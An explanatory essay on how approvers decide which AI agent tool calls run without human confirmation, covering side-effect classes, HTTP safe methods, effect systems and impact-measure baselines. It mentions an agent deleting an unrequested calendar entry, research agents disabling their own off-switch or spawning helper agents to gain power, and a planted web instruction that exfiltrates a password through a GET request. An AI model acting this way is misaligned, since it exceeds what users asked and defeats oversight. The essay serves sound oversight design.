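# Deciding which AI agent actions may run without approval: classifying tool calls by their side effects

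## Tool calls, side effects and permission

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act as well as write. It may search a calendar, edit a file, run a command or send a message, and some of these actions do far more harm than others when they go wrong. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take immediately and which must wait for approval. The usual approach is to sort actions by their side effects, meaning the changes they cause outside the model, and to check only the actions that change something. "Side effect" is a neutral term here, so an email that the user asked the agent to send counts as one.

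### The model, the harness and the call

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a calendar. It can write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text.

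OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, illustrates the cycle with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model responds with a call to the weather tool, with Paris as the location. The application runs its own code with that input and sends the model the result, such as 25 degrees. The model then either writes its answer or makes another call, and the cycle can repeat as often as the task requires.

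The harness is the program that keeps this cycle going. It runs the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges that usage is unsettled: some people use "harness" for everything in an agent except the model, while others use a separate word, "scaffolding", for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. The narrow sense, which excludes scaffolding, is the useful one for questions of permission.

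An approver is whatever decides whether a proposed tool call may run. It can step in after the model requests the call and before the harness executes it. The approver can be a line in a settings file, a second model or a person looking at a dialog box. It has to protect the environment state, meaning the files, databases, accounts, messages and running services that a call could change. The agent's own account of its work can't replace checking that state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

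### Four calls in an office

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Suppose a user of an assistant like this writes, "Move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at ten and let the guests know." The assistant then makes four tool calls.

The first call searches the calendar for the meeting. It returns Thursday's event, which has three guests, and an entry with the same name from last month. The second call changes the time of Thursday's event. The third emails the three guests. The agent uses the fourth to tidy up by deleting last month's entry, which the user never mentioned.

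Most people would let an agent search their calendar without asking. A failed search leaves the calendar unchanged and wastes a few seconds, whereas a wrong email has already reached its recipients. Surveys suggest the same preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners who use agents about permissions. It found that 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to grant deletion, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. These answers rank permissions against one another and come from people who mostly have coding tools in mind, so they don't predict what office workers would approve. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found similar caution among people outside the software industry. Its 35 participants each set a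 standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for several kinds of action. Thirty-one chose "ask" for sending or publishing, and 29 chose it for deletion.

Moving the meeting is the doubtful case. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools by effect, and two of their classes matter here. A "write" changes something that the agent can correct later, and the agent only has to read what it is about to change first. A "destructive" call makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, so the agent must propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Under this scheme, the agent can move the meeting without asking, but it needs confirmation to send the email or carry out the deletion. The email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because Kovalenko and Redchych classify calls by their consequences, and the recipients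 have read it. Practitioners seem warier about writes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, though the survey combined the three in one item, and 81.3% were more willing to grant a request with a clearly bounded scope.

Agent designers also differ on which actions need approval. Few favour asking about every action, which *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal agent, argues would make the agent unusable in practice. *SemaClaw* lets tools that stay within the agent's own system, such as memory retrieval, run freely, and requires consent each time a tool reaches beyond it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), on a platform for scientific computing, comes closer to the usual rule. Reading logs or documentation needs no approval, and under the default setting neither do edits inside the user's own project folders.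 Writes elsewhere in the home directory always require confirmation, partly because an unnoticed change to the agent's configuration could widen its permissions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) leaves the decision to a model, which is instructed to require human approval when an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, or when in doubt.

The choice affects even a small errand. If the calendar is an outside service, SemaClaw's rule produces four approval prompts for the session above, including one for the search. Magentic-UI's instructions would probably produce two.

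### Missed dangers and false blocks

An approver can let a harmful call through, which is called a missed danger, or stop a harmless one, which is called a false block. Approving the deletion of last month's calendar entry was a missed danger if the entry held the only notes of that meeting. Stopping the calendar search would be a false block.

An approver can eliminate false blocks by allowing every call, or missed dangers by blocking every call. Real approvers fall between these extremes, and most rely on some measure of suspicion, such as a classifier's score or a person's unease. Harmful and harmless calls overlap on any such measure. For example, deleting a stale entry looks much like deleting a live one. Lowering the threshold for stopping a call therefore catches more harmful calls, but also more of the harmless calls that resemble them.

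Making an approver stricter can block many more harmless calls for each additional harmful call it catches. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 calls, ten of them harmful, and its approver misses 20% of the harmful calls and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore misses two harmful calls and blocks about 20 harmless ones. A stricter approver that misses only 10% of harmful calls but blocks 6% of harmless ones would miss one harmful call and block about 59 harmless ones. Preventing the loss of a customer database would justify the roughly 40 extra interruptions, but preventing the loss of a calendar entry hardly would.

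Yan measured the trade-off between missing forbidden tools and interrupting the user needlessly. The approver tested used a language model to sort tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, based on each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan then simulated a rule of "never" for each category. The approver failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that did not. When Yan had it refer low-confidence classifications to the user, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, and the share of other tools that caused a needless stop or prompt rose to 7%. The remaining 11% were high-confidence mistakes, which a policy of asking when unsure cannot catch. Yan chose the tools partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, but the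 trade-off runs in the same direction.

Asking a person to approve a call is milder than blocking it, since the person can still say yes. But each needless prompt takes some of their attention, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them.

The two errors trade off when an approver can only become stricter or laxer on the same information. Better information can reduce both at once, so it matters what an approver gets to see.

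### What an approver can go on

In the example of deleting last month's calendar entry, the simplest thing to check is the tool's label. The developer of the calendar tool may have marked it as destructive, and a rule can be based on that label. But the label applies to the whole tool, so it is the same for deleting an old entry as for deleting tomorrow's board meeting. The label also has to be honest. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether tools' names and descriptions fully describe what they do, at least for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking agents to outside services.

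The text of the call also gives the arguments, here the identifier of the calendar entry. A fixed rule can match patterns in that text, and a model can compare it with the user's request. The text may be nearly enough to judge a calendar call, but it is much less adequate for shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to operate a computer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shall We Approve?* that a file edit specifies its changes in the call itself, while a command can run a script whose contents don't appear in the command.

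When a call's side effects are unknown, an approver can use a model to read the call and predict what it would probably do. But if a script does something its name does not suggest, the prediction will tend to be based on the name rather than on what the script does.

Instead of predicting a call's effects, software can observe them through pre-execution. It runs the call in an isolated copy of the environment, records what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. Wu and colleagues built an approver for shell commands this way. In their tests, using predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while using observed effects reduced both. A rollback restores the copy but can't recall anything that has left it, so they cut the copy off from the network. For example, a deletion can be tested safely in a duplicate calendar, but a test email sent to real guests can't be recalled.

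Last, a person can judge the call. The user may be the only one who knows that last month's entry holds the notes. But the user sees only a short description of the call, often while doing other work, and can misread it. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action expecting one thing and then watching the agent do another.

### Change, reversal and intent

When people ask whether a call is safe to run, they are usually asking whether it changes anything, whether the agent can undo the change, and whether the user wanted it. The answers to each question differ among the four calls in the office session.

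| Call | Does it change anything? | Can the agent undo it? | Did the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the meeting | No | Nothing to undo | Yes, the request implies it |
| Move the meeting | Yes | Yes, by moving it back | Yes |
| Email the guests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete last month's entry | Yes | Only if the calendar keeps deleted entries | The user never asked for it |

The first column is hard to fill in because even a search may leave traces, such as a log entry, and an exact definition has to specify which traces count. The second column depends as much on the setting as on the call. For example, one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so that files deleted by mistake can be recovered.

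The email and the deletion show why the third column needs to be separate. A rule about reversibility may well treat them alike, but the email is half of the errand, while the agent added the deletion itself. If the user had written "and clear out the old entry", the same deletion call would have been part of the job. The approver can't tell the difference from the call alone and has to know what the user requested. Practitioners seem to judge this way. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% were less willing to grant a permission request that did not fit the task.

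Yan separates what a task requires from how the user would like it handled. A user who asks an agent to book an airport ride may still want it to check with them before spending the money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are each acceptable but together bring about something the user ruled out. Suppose the user had added that the client must not hear of the new date yet, and the client is among the meeting's guests. Looking up the guest list is fine, and emailing guests about a change is usually fine too, but here the emails would reveal the date to the client. An approver that considers one call at a time, without seeing the user's instruction and the guest list, has no reason to stop either call.

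The usual rule is to let calls without side effects run without approval. This settles the first question and also the second, since a call that changes nothing leaves nothing to undo, but it doesn't settle the third. Among the actions in Yan's study that went beyond the assigned task, two only read data, namely the user's recent bank transactions and private messages. Participants wrote sixteen "never" rules, ten of which were about access to private information.

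## What it means for a call to have no side effects

An approver that lets calls without side effects run freely needs a way to identify them. The obvious method is to compare the environment before and after each call and check for any difference.

### Comparing the state before and after

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, write this comparison down formally. Their system, ToolMaker, turns the code that scientists publish with their papers into tools that an agent can call. Its agents install software in a container, an isolated computing environment that ToolMaker can save and restore. If e is the state of the container, an action takes e and produces a new state e′ and an output o:

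e → (e′, o)

An action is read-only when e′ = e. Reading a file, for example, returns its text as o and leaves the container unchanged. A write action is one that may change e, but it doesn't always do so. Saving a file with its existing contents, for instance, changes nothing.

ToolMaker depends on the distinction between read and write actions. While an agent installs a program, ToolMaker records only the write actions, then joins them into a script that rebuilds the same environment from scratch. The script can leave out the read actions only if they changed nothing.

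Taken literally, though, the condition e′ = e excludes most calls that people would describe as reads. When the office assistant searches the calendar, the calendar service probably adds a line to a log. Many file systems record when someone last opened each file. Software often caches results so that it can answer repeated requests faster, and a commercial database may charge for each search. All of these change the environment, so an approver that applied the definition strictly would stop nearly every search.

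A call has no side effects if it doesn't change the parts of the environment that matter, which are called the designated state. If e is the environment before the call and e′ is the environment after it, this means d(e′) = d(e), where d gives the designated state. For the office assistant, the designated state might include events, messages, contacts and tasks, but not logs or caches. The calendar search would then have no side effects, but moving the meeting would, because it changes an event.

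The choice of what to include in d(e) determines whether borderline calls count as read-only. Opening an email often marks it as read, which matters to a user who relies on unread messages as a to-do list. A charge of a tenth of a cent is negligible for one search, but a million searches would cost $1,000. Two approvers can therefore disagree about whether the same call is read-only, and both be right by their own definitions. Comparing the state before and after a call can also mislead, because new mail may arrive during a search that didn't cause it. Fuller definitions avoid this by comparing the state after the call with what it would have been after a no-op.

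### Safe requests on the web

Programs that fetch web pages automatically needed a similar distinction long before language models could call tools. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, is the standard for the requests that browsers and other programs send to web servers. Each request names a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or DELETE, which asks the server to remove something. The standard calls a method "safe" if the client, the program that sends the request, neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. The safe methods are GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE.

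Safety in this sense depends on what the client asks for, even though the server may do other things. Most servers log every request, and Fielding counts a GET request as safe even though the log could fill the storage and crash the server. Clicking an advertisement is also safe, although the advertiser often pays for the click. Under the standard, the client isn't accountable for these effects because it didn't request them.

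*The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, is more explicit about which state "safe" refers to. It describes QUERY, a method for searches too long to fit in a web address, as safe with regard to the resource the request addresses.

The distinction between safe and unsafe requests serves a purpose similar to an approver's. It lets search engines follow links, and browsers fetch pages in advance, because safe requests should do no damage. Fielding also recommends that browsers present unsafe actions differently, so that users know about them before the request is sent.

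GET requests are meant to have no side effects, but this only works if website owners cooperate. Some content-editing software puts commands in web addresses, such as "page?do=delete", so a GET request to that address could delete the page. Fielding requires the owner to block the command when it arrives through a safe method such as GET. If the owner doesn't, the owner is at fault, but a search engine that follows every link will still delete pages, and so could an agent with permission to make any GET request. An approver that allows every GET request therefore relies on every site the agent visits to block such commands.

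### Four classes of effect

Calls that change something vary a lot, and so do calls that don't. Kovalenko and Redchych divide each group in two, giving four classes, which they apply to the tools of their simulated office and of a simulated online shop.

| Class | What the call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date; estimate a delivery | Skip it if the value is already known |
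| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events; look up an order | Don't repeat it unless there has been a write in between |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move an event; add an item to a cart | Read what it will change first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email; place an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

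Pure calls and reads both satisfy e′ = e, but a read's result depends on the state, so it can go out of date. Kovalenko and Redchych classify a current-date tool as pure, which works if a simulation keeps the date fixed. In a live system, the result would depend on the clock, so the tool would be a read.

Whether sending an email counts as a correctable write or as destructive depends on what the state includes. If the agent deleted the sent message from the user's mailbox, the mailbox would be exactly as it was before, so a definition that covered only the mailbox would treat sending as a correctable write. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive, which in effect makes the recipients' knowledge part of the designated state, although no software can inspect or restore that knowledge.

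Each tool also has two footprints, which list the resources it reads and those it writes. The footprints can depend on the call's arguments. In the simulated office, the tool that updates an event reads and writes only the event whose identifier it receives, while the tool that finds events reads all of them. Software that analyses an update call before the identifier is known treats the call as if it could read or write any event.

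We can use footprints to work out which calls affect one another. Two calls conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. In the office session from the previous section, searching the calendar a second time before moving the meeting would be redundant, because no call has written to the events. Searching again after the move could give a different answer. The contact lookup and the calendar search can run in either order because neither writes anything.

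In practice, footprints also specify the designated state. The calendar search's footprint doesn't include the log, so adding a log entry doesn't count as a change. A footprint is useful only if it is correct. Kovalenko and Redchych could ensure this because they wrote the tools themselves.

### Effects that a compiler can check

The idea of declaring effects comes from programming languages. Kovalenko and Redchych trace it to a 1988 paper by Lucassen and Gifford on type-and-effect systems. A type system lets a compiler check what kind of value each part of the code produces. An effect system also records which regions of memory each part reads and writes. A function takes on the effects of any function it calls, so a write stays on the record even if a programmer wraps it in a harmless-looking function. The compiler can then identify the pure parts and reorder them without changing the result.

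*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses Haskell to apply this to agents. Haskell is a programming language that marks any code performing input or output with the type IO, and the mark spreads to every expression that contains such code. When a program calls the agent, the agent writes code, and the compiler checks that code before it runs. If the code must produce a plain integer, it cannot read a file, contact a server or change any state, because doing so would give it the wrong type.

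An agent that can only calculate is of limited use, so the paper also describes an agent that compiles a bibliography. This agent needs to fetch papers from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and add entries to a file. Its type permits only three approved operations and any computation without side effects. However, Haskell includes a few functions that bypass the type system, and an agent that could use them could escape the restriction.

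Other designs check the code both before and while it runs. *ETAS* (2026) presents an agent programming language whose compiler lists the effects each workflow may request. A programmer can change how the system handles a request, say by sending emails to a test mailbox, but the request stays on the list. Where the compiler can't determine which path the program will take, a monitor checks the calls as they happen.

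*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that sets the level of scrutiny for each tool based on its declared effects and on tokens that limit its reach. A file token, for example, specifies the folders the agent may write to. An irreversible call can skip review only if a token has limited its reach in advance. The harness also offers the model only the tools that its tokens cover, so an approver never has to refuse a call to a forbidden tool.

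Compilers can analyse only the code they are given. A compiler might establish that a tool contacts a calendar service and does nothing else, but it can't establish what the service's computers do with the request. For tools that other companies run, the approver again relies on a declaration.

### Why one scale is not enough

The four classes run from harmless to dangerous, but an approver can't rely on that scale alone. Kovalenko and Redchych found it useful to label separately whether each tool is idempotent, meaning that making the same call twice leaves the same state as making it once. A call may or may not be idempotent, and the agent may or may not be able to undo it. All four combinations occur in an ordinary office.

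| Call | Does a repeat leave the same state? | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move an event | Yes | Yes |
| Create an event | No, it creates a duplicate | Yes, by deleting the event |
| Delete an event | Yes | Only if a copy exists |
| Send an email | No, the recipients get it twice | No |

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out too much. They study agents that combine calls to independent services, and distinguish five properties of a call: idempotence, invertibility, commutativity, determinism and control over when its effect becomes visible.

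Idempotence matters most when an agent doesn't know whether a call worked. Suppose it pays an invoice and the connection fails before any confirmation arrives. Retrying may pay the invoice twice, but assuming the payment succeeded may leave it unpaid. If the payment call were idempotent, repeating it would have no further effect, so the agent could safely try again. Fielding uses the same property to decide when a program may automatically resend a web request. Idempotent calls can still be very harmful. Deleting a customer database is idempotent because a second attempt does no further damage, but the first attempt destroys the data.

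An effect is invertible if another call can undo it. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so two similar calls can differ in invertibility. Even a successful cancellation may come too late, since a supplier may already have acted on an offer by the time the agent withdraws it.

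Two calls commute if they have the same combined effect in either order, and a call is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Trofimov and Novikov point out that adding to a counter commutes but is not idempotent. If a counter stands at 5 and two agents each add 1, it reaches 7 whichever agent goes first, but an accidental repeat takes it to 8. They also point out that deleting is idempotent but does not commute. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but if another agent is saving a new version, a file remains only if the save happens last.

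Whether two calls commute depends on both of them, so a label on one tool can't record it. It can also depend on the state of the system. Two withdrawals of €60 commute if the account holds €200. If it holds €100 and does not allow overdrafts, only the withdrawal that runs first succeeds.

A call is deterministic if it does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state. Tools that use a language model are often not deterministic. If an agent repeats a call to a tool that writes and sends replies to customers, a customer may receive two replies that contradict each other. Determinism doesn't make repeating a call safe, though, because a deterministic payment tool can still make the same payment twice.

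The remaining property, control over visibility, is perhaps the most useful to an approver. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that sends a job offer before the company has approved the hire, and the company then refuses. If the agent can prepare the letter and hold it back, a person can see the finished letter before approving its release. Some services offer something similar, such as a price quote or a reservation that expires. But an agent negotiating on someone's behalf can't always wait, because it can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer.

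### Reads that expose secrets

A call that leaves the designated state unchanged may still do harm, although it has counted as harmless so far. In their formal definition, Wölflein and colleagues describe the full state of their system as a pair, (h, e), where h is the conversation history. After each call, the harness adds the call and its output to h, and the model uses h to choose the next call. A read leaves e unchanged, but it always changes h and so can affect what the model does next.

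Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program can't connect to its database. The agent reads the program's settings file, which contains the database password, then posts a question on a public forum and includes the file. The read changed nothing in the environment, but without it the agent could not have published the password. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this route, where data an agent may legitimately read ends up, without authorisation, in the arguments of a later call.

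An approver that checks every write could stop the forum post, but it might miss the secret leaving through another read. Fielding warns that the address in a GET request can itself contain sensitive information. An attacker could plant an instruction on a web page telling the agent to fetch an address with the password added to the end. The request is safe by the HTTP definition and doesn't change the user's files, messages or calendar. But the attacker's server receives the password and can log it, and the designated state usually leaves out that kind of change.

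Classifying effects more finely doesn't necessarily help. Kovalenko and Redchych's rule for reads is only meant to prevent pointless repetition, and Trofimov and Novikov explicitly exclude security violations from their analysis. Effect systems can help more because they can treat reading as an effect. In the Haskell example, an agent restricted to returning an integer can't open the settings file. *Language-Based Agent Control* also restricts which values each operation can take, so the bibliography agent can add only entries from DBLP.

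Most agents don't run inside such a type system, but an approver can still use the idea. It could require approval before the agent reads sensitive files or mailboxes, or it could allow those reads and after that require approval for every request that leaves the user's systems, including GET requests. The second rule lets the agent work with sensitive data locally, but once the agent has read any, even an ordinary web search needs approval.

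## Doing nothing as the baseline for measuring an effect

Comparing the environment before and after a call works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose an agent lists the files in a folder on a busy server while other programs add 20 lines to an audit log. If the log is part of the designated state, the comparison attributes those 20 lines to the agent's call, even though the call only listed files.

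It is better to compare the log with what it would have been if the agent had made no call. The log would still have had 1,020 lines, so the call's effect is 1,020 − 1,020 = 0. Before-and-after comparison can also miss harm. If the agent had switched off logging, the log would have had 1,000 lines both before and after, 20 fewer than if the agent had done nothing.

The state used for comparison is the baseline, and the action of doing nothing is a no-op. Most of the theory of baselines comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A designer might reward a robot for crossing a room but forget to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for side effects:

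total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The number β sets how much side effects matter relative to the task. An approver doesn't train the agent, but it also needs a baseline to measure side effects against. A baseline that gives a trained agent bad incentives will lead an approver to bad decisions.

### Three baselines

Let S(t, k) be the state after t steps if the agent acts for the first k steps and then does nothing. The actual state after t steps is S(t, t), which can be compared with three common baselines.

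| Baseline | What it assumes | Formula | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world stands still | S(0, 0) | Encourages interference with natural change |
| Inaction | The agent never acted | S(t, 0) | Encourages the agent to undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent skipped only its latest step | S(t, t − 1) | Misses delayed effects |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that if the baseline is the starting state, even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a side effect. An agent penalised for side effects then has a reason to stop the clock. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But under most of the penalties that used the starting state,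 it took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and made the starting state impossible to restore. An approver that uses this baseline might likewise favour a tool call that blocks all incoming mail, because it keeps the mailbox unchanged.

An agent can do harm by keeping things unchanged. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat an agent as detrimental if the outcome is worth less than it would have been with no agent. In their example, people keep improving the environment when no agent is present. This no-agent baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the environment as it is and 3.7 from later improvements. An agent that prevented all change would achieve only 4.1, so it would count as detrimental.

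The inaction baseline avoids this problem because it allows the rest of the world to keep changing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare a world in which someone turns an AI on with one in which it stays off. To give the second world a nonzero probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

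Measuring effects against doing nothing can lead an agent to undo its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will break when it reaches the end, and an agent that earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. In their experiments, agents with this baseline often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

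An approver would make a similar mistake in the office session if it compared the calendar after each call with the one that would exist without the agent. Once the agent had moved the budget meeting from Thursday to Friday, a harmless search would appear to have changed the meeting's date, and the call that moved the meeting back to Thursday would bring the calendar closest to the baseline.

Some undoing is desirable, though. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving. A coding agent should similarly delete its temporary files. Naiff and Goel worry more about reversing old changes, because other people may have relied on them. For example, guests may have already rearranged their Fridays when the agent moves a meeting back.

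The stepwise inaction baseline compares the latest action with doing nothing at that step. The moved meeting is in both outcomes, so the later search is measured as having no effect. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent schedules a script that will delete a folder at midnight. Immediately afterwards, the only difference is a new entry in the schedule. When the folder disappears, the deletion is already part of the baseline for whatever the agent does next, so it is not attributed to any call.

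The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which extends both branches into the future without further action by the agent. After k more steps, the states to compare are S(t + k, t) and S(t + k, t − 1). Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later times and give the near future more weight. A rollout that stops at a fixed time misses any effect that comes later, so a one-hour rollout starting at eleven in the morning would miss the midnight deletion.

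Rollouts don't solve every problem with delayed effects. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo points out that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to offset an unwanted effect it has already set in motion. If the agent realises that it scheduled the deletion by mistake, cancelling it counts as a change, because the deletion would now happen if the agent did nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested the three baselines in five small grid worlds, keeping the rest of their method the same. The version with stepwise inaction and rollouts behaved as intended in all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving on its own, and with the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. Most of the grids came from earlier papers, and each tests for a particular fault. The planning agents also had perfect models of the environment.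 The results confirm that the faults can occur, but don't measure how often they would occur in real work.

Stepwise inaction with a rollout fits a decision about a single call best, because the approver is choosing only whether to run this call, and the earlier calls have already happened. The inaction baseline is better for reviewing a whole session, because it captures everything the agent changed.

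### Measuring the distance from the baseline

An approver also needs to know how large a difference is. Counting changed files is a poor measure, since one lost contract can matter more than a thousand rewritten temporary files. Two measures from this literature are instead based on what remains possible after the action.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many states the agent can no longer get to. If R(x → y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N is the number of possible states, the distance is:

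D = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → y) − R(current → y), 0)

The sum covers every possible state y. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count.

Suppose the environment consists of two files, A and B, each present or absent. The agent can delete a file but can't recreate one. If it deletes A and no backup exists, it can no longer reach any state where A is present.

| State | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after it deletes A |
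|---|---|---|
| Both files present | Yes | No |
| Only A present | Yes | No |
| Only B present | Yes | Yes |
| Neither present | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four states have become unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Deleting both files would raise it to 0.75, because only the empty state would remain reachable. If A has a backup, the penalty for deleting A is zero when the number of steps needed to restore it is ignored. If reachability falls by 1% for each step, the penalty is about 0.005.

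Krakovna and colleagues reject the simpler approach of measuring only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, because any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

Attainable utility, the measure used by Turner and colleagues, considers goals instead of states. It asks how well the agent could achieve each of several goals from the current state and from the baseline, then adds up the absolute differences. Averaged over M goals, the distance is:

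D = (1/M) × Σ |V(baseline) − V(current)|

Here V is the most reward the agent could earn for a given goal. In the example with two files, suppose the goals are to publish A, to publish B and to publish a document that combines them, each worth 1. After the agent deletes A, it can achieve only the goal of publishing B, so the distance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

The goals don't have to include the one the user cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their grids. Their explanation is that damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. For example, broken factory equipment affects every product someone might have made with it.

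Attainable utility uses absolute differences, so it counts gains as well as losses. An agent that gives itself administrator rights can reach more states than before. Relative reachability gives no penalty for this, but attainable utility counts the new power as a change. Turner and colleagues chose absolute differences for a similar reason. In one of their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off-switch, because staying on did not reduce their abilities.

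Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains can hinder improvements that people want. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which the agent creates a second agent and lets it acquire the power. The measure covers only what the first agent can achieve, so it may change little. Coding agents that can start other agents could easily use this loophole.

Neither measure is practical in its exact form for a real workspace. Thirty files that can each be present or absent have over a billion possible states, and relative reachability compares every pair of states. It also weights all states equally unless someone supplies weights, so the penalty for losing a cache could be as large as the penalty for losing a customer database. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but replaces the optimal values with scores from any scoring function.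 Its method then adjusts the penalty's strength during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This avoids calculating what is reachable, but the result depends on whether the scores track the harm that matters.

### A definition for agent actions

These ideas also appear in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents. Chen wants to price each risky action before it runs, which requires defining which actions need a price.

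Chen divides the environment into internal and external state. A contract specifies which external parts count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, permissions and running services. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions:

1. For at least one of these parts, the probability distribution of the next state differs from the distribution under the no-op.
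2. The agent can't reverse the change by itself, freely and at once, within the limits of time and cost set by the contract.

The second condition makes Chen's term narrower than "side effect" in the neutral sense. Moving the budget meeting changes the calendar, but it isn't side-effect-bearing if the agent can move the meeting back without difficulty or loss and the calendar hasn't notified anyone. Emailing the guests meets both conditions. Deleting last month's entry meets the second condition only if the agent can't quickly recover it.

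Much depends on the contract. Chen lists database writes as examples of actions with side effects, yet an agent could immediately reverse many of them. The first condition also covers only the next step. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the scheduling call meets the condition at that moment only if the schedule is one of the designated parts.

### Comparing a call with a safe default

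Chen scores an action by comparing it with a safe default instead of with doing nothing. The safe default is the least committing action that still serves the same intent. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft; for paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for approval; and for deleting a database table, it is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. If the system refuses the original action, it can run the default and preserve some of the agent's work.

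The contract has to fix each default in advance. Otherwise, the company operating the agent could see the price and then choose a riskier default, making the original action look cheap by comparison.

The price is based on a difference in risk:

c = ρ(loss if executed) − ρ(loss under the default)

The function ρ, called a risk measure, turns a range of possible losses into one number. The losses are measured at the end of a fixed period, so they can include delayed effects. On both sides of the comparison, the agent is assumed to follow the same policy afterwards. If c is negative, Chen sets the charge to zero.

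Suppose an agent wants to make a payment that has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros, while preparing a draft can't lose anything. If ρ is the expected loss, c = 0.01 × 10,000 − 0 = 100 euros. Chen prefers entropic risk, which gives extra weight to large losses:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln(E[exp(γL)])

E stands for the average over possible outcomes, and a higher γ means more aversion to large losses. With γ = 0.0005, the payment's risk is:

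c = 2,000 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(5)) ≈ 1,810 euros

The same payment therefore costs about 18 times as much under entropic risk as under expected loss. The price also depends heavily on γ, rising from about 170 euros at γ = 0.0001 to about 5,400 at γ = 0.001. Errors in the model affect the price too. If the chance of loss is really 2%, the price at the original γ should be about 2,750 euros.

The default can determine whether the payment looks risky. Suppose leaving it as a draft means missing the deadline and paying a 150-euro late fee. By expected loss, c = 100 − 150 = −50 euros, so paying at once is less risky. By entropic risk, c is still about 1,660 euros.

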